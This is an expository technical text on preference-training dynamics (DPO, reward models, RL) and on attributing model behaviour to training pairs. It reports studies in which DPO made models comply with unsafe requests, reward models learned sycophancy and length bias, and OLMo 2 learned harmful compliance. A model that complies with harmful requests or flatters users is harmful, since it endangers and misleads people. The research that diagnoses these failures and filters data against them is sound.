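The factor β(1 − a) shrinks as training widens the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers. With β = 0.1, it starts at 0.05, because the model is still identical to the reference model and a is 0.5. Once the gap has widened by 20, the factor is 0.012, and at 50 it is 0.0007. If the gap has narrowed by 20, the factor is 0.088. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a model's text degenerate. The weighting depends on how the gap has changed since training began, so a pair that the reference model already ordered correctly gets the same initial weight as any other.

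### Two kernel terms

Ren and Sutherland put this gradient into the decomposition they use for SFT. For answers of one token, a step on the pair changes the prediction on an observed text χ_o by:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid\chi_o) \approx -\eta\beta(1-a)\,A(\chi_o)\left[K(\chi_o,\chi^+)\,G^+ - K(\chi_o,\chi^-)\,G^-\right]$$

G⁺ and G⁻ are the SFT residuals on the chosen and rejected answers, and χ⁺ and χ⁻ are the prompt together with each answer. The first term is an ordinary SFT step on the chosen answer, and the second is an SFT step on the rejected answer with the sign reversed. Each term has its own eNTK.

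For whole answers, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The change in any query q is then roughly ηβ(1 − a) times ∇q · (g⁺ − g⁻). Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, apply this to the chosen answer itself, which gives:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta\beta(1-a)\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\cdot g^-\right)$$

The chosen answer becomes less probable if g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the log-probability of the chosen answer changes in proportion to −1 and that of the rejected answer in proportion to −3. The gap between them changes in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative and equals 2 here, so the gap widens even though both log-probabilities fall.

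Jian and colleagues also state that the chosen answer's probability never falls by more than the rejected answer's. This is true of log-probabilities but not always of probabilities. In this example, if the chosen answer starts at 0.4 and the rejected answer at 0.1, a small step lowers the chosen answer's probability by a third more than the rejected answer's.

An experiment tracked both sides of the formula during the training of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and the term in brackets went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts.

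### The squeezing effect

When both answers in a preference pair lose probability, other answers must gain it. Suppose a model gives three next tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and one training step is taken to lower the probability of one of them, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
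| After a step against token 3 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| After a step against token 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The step against token 3 lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the logits of tokens 1 and 2 by their current probabilities, 0.70 and 0.25. The average change, weighted by the probabilities, is about 0.51. Token 2's logit rises by only half that much, so token 2 becomes less probable even though nothing in the data disfavors it. Token 1 gains the probability that the other two lose.

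Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier that trains only its output layer, a step against one label always raises the probability of the most probable remaining label. The other labels' probabilities tend to fall when one label already dominates and the rejected label is improbable. Off-policy preference data, whose answers come from people or other models, often meet both conditions. On-policy answers are sampled from the model itself, so a rejected answer is more likely to have a high probability under the model. The step is then more like the one against token 1, which makes both of the other tokens more probable.

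### When the two answers share a context

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which can cancel the squeezing effect. Suppose token 2 is chosen and token 3 is rejected after the same preceding text. The push towards token 2 changes the logits of tokens 1, 2 and 3 by −0.70, +0.75 and −0.05, and the push against token 3 changes them by +0.70, +0.25 and −0.95. The changes add up to 0, +1 and −1, because the terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel. The new probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. When training acts directly on the logits like this, the chosen token always becomes more probable.

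The squeezing effect depends on the chosen and rejected tokens having different contexts. Two answers to one prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, training pushes down each rejected token without pushing up a chosen token in the same context, and these updates affect the chosen answer through the eNTK.

However, a real model can't change its logits one by one, so the chosen token's logit can fall even in a shared context. Suppose training can adjust only one number in the model's hidden state, and raising it by 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training has to raise this number, because that lowers "Never" more than "No".

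| | "Yes" | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| After a step of 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in language models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say with one token whether it agreed. They trained each model briefly on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

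| Model | Chosen and rejected tokens | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for any fall in the chosen answers' log-probability while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability shifts to equally good answers, as in the last row, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

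Their explanation involves the unembeddings, the vectors W that the output layer multiplies by the hidden state to get each token's logit. For any token z other than the chosen and rejected tokens, the log-probability rises in proportion to W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected), apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards a token with the opposite meaning. This can happen without limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long answers, which earlier researchers had blamed.

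### Measurements during DPO

Ren and Sutherland repeated their SFT experiments with DPO, tracking the same kinds of probe text. The log-probability of the chosen answers typically rose at first and then fell, while that of the rejected answers fell faster throughout. ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answers fell faster than the originals, which DPO pushes up directly. Rephrasings of the rejected answers fell more slowly than their originals, but faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones. The kernel terms explain this order well, but the two opposing pushes on chosen and rejected answers don't alone explain why every kind of probe text lost probability.

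To find where the probability had gone, they gave the model each chosen answer up to each token position and recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, the chosen answers' own log-probability rose from −130 to −90 during SFT.

The model predicts each of these most probable tokens from the dataset's preceding text, not from its own previous choices, so together they don't form an answer that the model would write. The measurement shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as expected from the squeezing effect. But the shared-parameter effect that Razin and colleagues describe can also move probability to other tokens, and the measurement doesn't rule it out.

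Longer SFT should strengthen the squeezing effect, because it makes the model's predictions more concentrated and the rejected answers less probable. Ren and Sutherland also compared DPO after one epoch of SFT with DPO after ten, and the log-probabilities fell faster during DPO after ten epochs.

They therefore tried training on both answers in each pair during SFT, so that the rejected answers would be more probable when DPO began. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with two epochs of SFT. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the resulting model's answers to about 1,000 test prompts with those of a model trained in the usual way.

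| Epochs of DPO | Win rate judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The modified model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, and better afterward. Its probabilities for other texts also fell more slowly, which supports the explanation. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the two judges disagree by up to 14 percentage points and the comparison covers only one small model.

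### Finding the pairs responsible

A developer who wants to prevent likelihood displacement needs to know which pairs cause it. Jian and colleagues' condition would identify them, but it requires two full gradients per pair. Razin and colleagues propose a score that needs only hidden states, which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = s^+\cdot s^- - \|s^+\|^2$$

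Here s⁺ is the sum of the final hidden states that predict each token of the chosen answer, and s⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The formula has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer to become less likely, g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² > 0. In the output layer, the residuals weight the hidden-state dot products, but the formula sets these weights to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined. The underlying theory treats every hidden state as a free parameter, so it ignores how earlier layers link different texts.

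The score depends heavily on length. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a pair with 10 chosen and 20 rejected tokens would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. Swapping the answers would give 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. Real hidden states somewhat resemble this case. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden states of different answers were positive, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers.

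To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For all the models, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell more after training on higher-scoring groups, and it rose after training on the lowest-scoring groups. They could not identify the pairs that caused the displacement by ranking them by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, or by the dot product of the two answers' last hidden states. CHES may succeed partly because it is sensitive to length, since a longer rejected answer usually contributes more downward pushes.

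### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Razin and colleagues then studied a case where displacement does harm. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as better than other answers, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or neither was. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

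DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Lowering the probability of one refusal apparently lowered the probability of similar ones, including the chosen one, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. The models had written the answers in the pairs themselves, so using on-policy data does not reliably prevent displacement, even if it weakens the squeezing effect.

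Razin and colleagues filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added SFT loss on the chosen answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

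Most pairs with low scores contained one refusal and one harmful answer. When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, refusal rates fell as they had with the full dataset. A developer could therefore probably get much of the benefit without computing scores, by discarding pairs whose answers are both refusals or both harmful. The CHES score would be more useful for preferences that don't divide answers into obvious kinds.

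Discarding pairs also throws away whatever they could teach. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, keep every pair and weaken the penalty on some tokens of the rejected answer, such as correct arithmetic in a solution that goes wrong later. Before training, they take the dot product of each rejected token's gradient with the chosen answer's gradient and with the average over all chosen answers. They keep the larger of the two as the token's score s_t. The token's penalty is then multiplied by:

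$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token gets a small weight if its gradient points in much the same direction as the chosen answer's, because penalising the token would also lower that answer's probability.

Dutulescu and colleagues tested this method on OLMo 3 7B with a filtered set of about 209,000 pairs. It scored 0.97 points higher than ordinary DPO on average over 11 benchmarks. When they lowered β, DPO became much worse, while their method continued to improve. But the formula can produce only weights between 0.27 and 0.73, and a token with a score of zero gets 0.5, so the method weakens the whole downward push as well as redistributing it. Part of the gain could come from the weakening alone.

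### DPO as a maximum-margin classifier

One pair's effect also depends on the other pairs, because its weight shrinks once the model separates it. In the kernel regime, it is possible to work out what this leads to over a long run. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, linearise the margin of pair i around the starting parameters:

$$m_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\left(\nabla\log\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i) - \nabla\log\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)\right)$$

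Δθ is the total change in the parameters. With this approximation, DPO becomes a logistic regression in which each pair has the features Φᵢ. Training with very small steps moves the parameters by a weighted sum of these features:

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i(t))\,dt$$

The weight Aᵢ grows quickly while the model ranks pair i incorrectly or by a small margin, and almost stops growing once the margin is large. An earlier theorem about logistic regression shows that the length of Δθ then grows without limit, while its direction approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin. Only the pairs with the smallest margin, called support pairs, determine this direction.

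For example, suppose a model has two parameters and three pairs, with features P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (2, 2). The direction with the largest minimum margin is (1, 1), and the support pairs are P and Q. Removing R would not change this direction, but removing P would turn it to (0, 1).

R matters a great deal in a shorter run, however. All three pairs start with equal weight, and R has the longest feature vector.

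| Margin of P and Q | Share of the parameter change that comes from R |
|---|---|
| 0, at the start | 67% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 11% |

The result assumes that a single change to the parameters can separate every pair in the linearised model, which may be false if the dataset has contradictory labels. It also assumes that training continues indefinitely, which no real run does, and that the eNTK stays fixed, which Sasaki and Sato acknowledge may not hold in large models.

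A test of the prediction added up σ(−mᵢ) for each of 1,000 pairs over real training runs and measured the share of the total that came from the top 10% of pairs. If all pairs had equal weight, that share would be 10%.

| Model | After 1 epoch | Partway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (100 epochs) | 39.6% (1,000 epochs) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (100 epochs) | 43.7% (1,000 epochs) |
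| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (2 epochs) | 52.5% (3 epochs) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (2 epochs) | 43.8% (3 epochs) |

The weights became more concentrated during training, as the theory predicts. But they were still almost equal after one epoch, so a few pairs are unlikely to determine the result of a single-epoch DPO run. Even at the end of training, the 10% of pairs with the largest weights held at most about half the total weight.

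Sasaki and Sato also prove that the number of support pairs is at most λ/γ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the pairs' features, and γ is the largest minimum margin that a parameter change of length 1 can achieve. For GPT-2 models trained on 100 pairs, this bound was 14 and 11 support pairs.

A pair's influence depends on the query as well as on the pair's weight. In the linearised model, pair i contributes Aᵢ(∇q · Φᵢ) to the change in a query q, so even a support pair with a large weight contributes nothing if its features are at right angles to the query's gradient. As with kernel regression, this contribution can differ from the effect of removing the pair and retraining.

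The same study reports that training on one preference dataset interferes less with another under DPO than under SFT. Interference here is the dot product between the update direction from one dataset and the average feature vector of the other, which was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO on GPT-2. This is partly because the chosen and rejected answers share many tokens, whose gradients largely cancel. However, the DPO features also include a factor β that the SFT features lack. At the common setting of β = 0.1, that factor alone would make the dot product ten times smaller.

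### When the model writes its own training answers

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to each prompt and a reward determines how strongly training reinforces them. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extends Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to this case. For one prompt, a step changes the prediction on an observed text by:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid\chi_o) \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(y)\sum_l A(\chi_o)\,K(\chi_o,\chi_l)\,\big(e_{y_l}-\pi(\cdot\mid\chi_l)\big)\Big]$$

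The average is over answers sampled from the current model. For each position l, χ_l is the prompt and the answer so far, and e is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere. The reward r̂ includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A positive reward makes the term an SFT step on the sampled answer, and a negative reward reverses that step.

Training on answers sampled from the model itself limits the squeezing effect. In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, suppose token 3 earns a reward of −1 and the others earn 0. The model produces token 3 one time in twenty, so the average push on the logits is a twentieth of the earlier one. The probability of token 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.247 instead of 0.18. An off-policy dataset could include token 3 as the rejected answer at every step, however rarely the model would produce it.

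Tomihari also uses the decomposition to explain why models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. The eNTK splits into two parts:

$$K(\chi_o,\chi_l) = (h_o\cdot h_l)\,I + W J_o J_l^\top W^\top$$

The first part of the kernel comes from changes to the output layer W and depends only on the similarity of the hidden states h. The second comes from changes to the earlier layers, and J is the matrix of derivatives of a hidden state with respect to those layers' parameters. The hidden states of different texts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If their dot products are positive, the first part pushes up a rewarded token more than any other token in every context, even where it doesn't fit. The model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so this tends to make it more confident.

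This argument is incomplete because it considers only one answer, which has a positive reward. If every answer earned the same reward, the updates from all possible samples would cancel on average. Confidence should therefore rise only if the more probable answers also tend to earn higher rewards, or if chance favours some answers in a limited number of samples.

Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The entropy of the model's first token, which is lower when its predictions are more concentrated, fell with every epoch, and the answers became less varied in both meaning and style. After one epoch on the high-reward half of the data, the average entropy was 1.5, compared with 2.4 for the low-reward half. When Tomihari sampled several answers per prompt and kept the best, the trained model's advantage over the SFT model shrank as the number of samples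 grew. Part of the improvement therefore came from more often producing good answers that the SFT model could already write.

These results fit the explanation but don't isolate the effect of the first part of the kernel, because maximising a reward concentrates probability on high-reward answers anyway, as the formula exp(r/β) shows.

The output layer also changed early, moving faster than any other group of parameters relative to its total change over the run. Tomihari therefore tried training it alone before training the whole model. The first stage hardly improved the reward, but in the second the reward rose faster than in ordinary training. The largest changes to the output layer were for tokens related to formatting and document structure, so it is not clear why training it first helped.

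Removing a prompt from reinforcement learning also changes the training data for the remaining prompts, because the model becomes different, writes different answers to them and receives different rewards. In a fixed DPO dataset, deleting one pair leaves the answers in the other pairs unchanged. The one-step formula accounts for the answers the model would give now, but not for how the step changes the answers it will train on later.

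## Tracing a behaviour back to preference data

Influence functions work for any differentiable training loss, so a developer can apply them to preference data by using the gradient of the loss on each preference pair. The resulting influence scores describe only the model trained on those pairs, which is the language model itself in methods like DPO and the reward model in methods that train one.

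### The influence of one pair

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its loss on a pair has the same form as the DPO loss, −log σ(m), but m is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The pair's influence on a query q is then:

$$\text{score} = (1-a)\,\nabla q^\top H^{-1}\big[\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big], \qquad a=\sigma(m)$$

In DPO, the language model's log-probabilities take the place of the rewards. With g⁺ and g⁻ as their gradients, the formula becomes:

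$$\text{score} = \beta(1-a)\,\nabla q^\top H^{-1}(g^+-g^-)$$

The reference model stays fixed during training, so it affects only a. As in the DPO gradient, the factor 1 − a is small for pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin.

The formula also predicts the effect of swapping a pair's labels. If s is the score without the factor 1 − a, deleting the pair changes the query by −(1 − a)s. Swapping removes the original pair and adds one with a score of −as, so it changes the query by −(1 − a)s − as = −s. Swapping therefore has twice the effect of deleting when a is 0.5, as it is for every pair at the start of DPO, and ten times the effect when a is 0.9.

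### Why attribution stops at the reward model

When developers use a separate reward model, reinforcement learning trains the language model on its own answers, and the preference pairs affect it only through the rewards. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, using both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The models then revealed private information from a conversation 12% more often on average, mainly because of the preference stage. The researchers used DataInf to estimate each pair's influence on the DPO-trained language models, but for PPO they could estimate only its influence on the reward model, because the pairs affect the language model only indirectly.

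The missing step is hard even in theory. Suppose reinforcement learning reaches its ideal solution, in which the model's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's times exp(r/β). If a pair changes the rewards by small amounts Δr, the log-probability of an answer changes by:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\Delta r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\,\Delta r(x,y')\Big]$$

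Reward-model attribution estimates the first term for a given answer. The second term is an average over every answer the language model might give. If a preference pair raises the reward of a flattering answer by 0.2 but raises the average reward by 0.3, the flattering answer becomes less probable. Real training also stops before reaching the ideal solution, and its result depends on which answers the model sampled.

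Li and colleagues compared their scores with their own judgement of selected pairs and found that the two mostly agreed. This is weak evidence, because they selected pairs that looked harmful. They also argue that the approximation is sound because the losses are convex. But the derivation requires the losses to be convex in the parameters, and a neural network's losses are convex in the rewards or log-probabilities, not in the parameters.

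### Finding biased labels

Attribution to a reward model is still useful for finding bad labels. People who compare answers may prefer longer ones, or ones that agree with the user, whether or not they are better. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such labels using the reward model's loss on a small validation set as the query. A positive score then means that giving a training pair more weight raises the validation loss.

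The choice of validation set determines which labels count as bad. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its quality and length. In one training pair, the chosen answer is worse than the rejected one by 1 and longer by 2, a difference of (−1, 2). If the chosen answer in a validation pair is better by 1 and shorter by 1, its difference is (1, −1). The dot product of the two differences is −3, so training on the first pair raises the validation loss. If the validation answer is instead better by 1 and longer by 2, the dot product is +3, and the same training pair lowers the loss.

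Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, after flipping some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. To find the flipped labels, they used validation pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and either short or free of flattery.

| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
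| Validation pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC of influence scores | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| Extra flipped labels found compared with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Extra flipped labels found compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.9% |

The comparisons with the two language models use equal false-alarm rates. Other detectors, which used the reward model's uncertainty or the distance between training and validation examples, had an AUC of about 0.6.

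The language models had a different task, because their prompts asked which answer was more helpful and didn't mention a particular bias to look for. The models also date from 2024, so a current one with a more specific prompt might do much better. In Rosser and colleagues' control experiment on SFT data, a language model judge found the harmful examples far more reliably than EK-FAC did.

An AUC of 0.711 also leaves many wrongly flagged pairs to check. For example, a method with this AUC could catch 60% of the flipped labels while wrongly flagging 30% of the others. Since only 4.17% of the labels were flipped, about one in twelve flagged pairs would then have a flipped label.

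The top of the ranking is more useful. Min and colleagues applied the length-bias test to the original Anthropic-HH labels and asked people to check the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. The reviewers judged 47 of the labels wrong and 15 pairs tied, compared with 13 wrong and 18 tied in a random sample of 100.

Fifty validation pairs were enough to detect the flipped labels. But the pairs had to resemble the training data, since the AUC fell to 0.620 with pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2. Flipping the labels of the worst-scoring pairs and retraining improved the reward model's accuracy on the validation sets. Those sets had also supplied the query, so the improvement doesn't show that the reward model improved in general.

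The method compresses each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, then applies DataInf. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores took another 92 seconds. Ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours because it had to compute the gradients twice instead of storing them.

Influence scores can also show a labeller how their priorities differ from an expert's. In a simulation with HelpSteer2, an expert and a non-expert each rated answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the non-expert used poor weights. The non-expert labelled 8,218 training pairs and the expert labelled 432 validation pairs. Min and colleagues used influence scores to separate the training pairs that helped predict the expert's labels from those that hurt, then used the difference to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement with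 the expert's labels rose by 15.8%, while two distance-based methods lowered it. The simulation assumes that the two labellers agree on each answer's score for every quality, which real labellers often wouldn't.

### Removing harmful pairs

Detecting a bad label is easier than showing that removing it improves the model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested removal on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, scored the training pairs by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst-scoring pairs and retrained the model.

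Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full dataset, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias note that this gain isn't statistically significant. The test set had 1,000 pairs, so an accuracy between 60% and 70% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and removed the original posts, so the reward model had to compare summaries without the text they summarised.

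Gradient similarity was better than influence functions at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the same share as ranked by influence functions left it at about 56%. But removing the pairs gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random.

The two rankings agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, but agreed on the most helpful ones only about as often as chance would predict. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that helpful pairs lie in flat directions of the loss, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix and the two methods should agree, but this implies the opposite pattern. Errors in the influence scores may be a better explanation. The researchers used conjugate gradients, which assumes the same Hessian at every step, but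 estimated the Hessian from a new batch of 20 pairs each time.

### Why the highest scores may not be best

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that DPO worked best on pairs with medium influence. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and scored each pair by the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. In their convention, a high score means that training on the pair lowers the validation loss. They then divided the training pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO on each third separately.

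| Pairs used | Loss on 300 test pairs | Average reward margin on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Medium scores | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Highest scores | Falls, then rises | Rises |

The result for the highest scores is possible because the average margin and the average loss can rise together, even though a larger margin means a lower loss on any single pair. If two pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If their margins change to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest-scoring pairs overfits to a narrow group of preferences. They attribute this to the validation set, which is an imperfect guide to what people want.

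Computing these scores for Llama-3.2-1B took ten hours, so Zhang and colleagues propose two cheaper measures that need no gradients. For the first, LossDiff, they train a copy of the model on the validation pairs and measure how much the loss on each training pair falls. If the copy takes one small step, the first-order estimate gives:

$$\text{LossDiff}(z) = L(z,\theta)-L(z,\theta_{\text{val}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

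For a short training run, LossDiff is therefore roughly proportional to the score it replaces. The second measure is the pair's current reward margin, m in the DPO loss. In the linearised model from Sasaki and Sato's work, the margin is the dot product of the pair's features with the total parameter change so far, which may explain why it correlates with influence. If training has moved the parameters in a direction that also helps on the validation pairs, pairs with a large margin will tend to have a high influence score.

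Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both measures. The forward passes took five minutes for Llama-3.2-1B, excluding model training. The researchers then tested the method on larger models, keeping 64% of UltraFeedback for the two models in the next table. A language model compared each DPO model's answers with the SFT model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

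| DPO training data | Llama-3.1-8B win rate | Qwen3-8B-Base win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by the two measures | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the pairs that the two measures rejected | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The rejected pairs were less useful, but models trained on them still beat the SFT model. For Qwen, a method that instead generates new pairs from the SFT model's own answers did better on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 74.1%. The measures selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a pair's value depends on the model as well as the data.

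These results are hard to reconcile with those of Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, whose reward model fell to chance without its highest-scoring pairs. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues scored pairs after some DPO training, when high-scoring pairs are often ones the model already ranks correctly, so removing them may do little harm. The two experiments also differ in the kind of model, the dataset and the test, so neither rules out the other's result.

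### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Planted labels give researchers a known answer to check against, but real problems may be less clear-cut. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 7B learned in ordinary DPO training. The model often complied with a harmful request if it came with an unrelated instruction about the form of the answer, but refused the same request without one. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

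To find the responsible pairs, the researchers compared activations instead of gradients. They collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and passed both models' answers through the SFT model. Let h be the SFT model's activations in one layer, averaged over tokens. The direction of the behaviour is:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[h(x_j,y_j^{\text{DPO}})-h(x_j,y_j^{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

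They ranked each training pair by the cosine between this direction and the difference between its own two answers:

$$\text{score}_i = \cos\big(b,\; h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The difference between the answers plays the same role as g⁺ − g⁻ in the DPO gradient. Unlike an influence function, the score does not account for curvature or for how well the model already separates the pair. To check the direction, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when the extra instruction was present.

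In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful and often included detailed instructions about tone or format, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. The developers of OLMo 2 had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. GPT-4o could have graded compliant answers higher for following the instructions closely, though the experiments don't test this.

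The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT model each time. They measured the behaviour on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

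Swapping had a larger effect than removing, as the influence formula predicts, but it slightly lowered the model's score on mathematics problems. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The last change also removes far more data, about 37% of the pairs if the 20 source models contributed equally, compared with 8% for the first change. Different ranking methods also selected different sets of four models.

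Filtering worked better here than it did for most of the SFT behaviours in Rosser and colleagues' experiments. The SFT version of OLMo 2 didn't show this behaviour, so it must have come from the DPO stage, whereas OLMo 3 already showed most of its behaviours before SFT.

Goodfire also compared its activation ranking with LESS, adapted to the DPO loss, and with a language model judge that scored how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The activation ranking worked best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed 3,000, the smallest number tested.

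| Ranking method | Cost of ranking the full dataset |
|---|---|
| Activation differences | 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, about $30 |
| Adapted LESS | 128 hours, about $320 |
| Language model judge | $500 |

These costs leave out the search for the 150 prompts, in which each of the two models answered 8,000 candidate requests 100 times with the extra instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of 3.2 million answers. The adapted LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them. Goodfire ran the comparison and adapted LESS itself, keeping the original settings for SFT data. LESS might do better if it were tuned for preference pairs.

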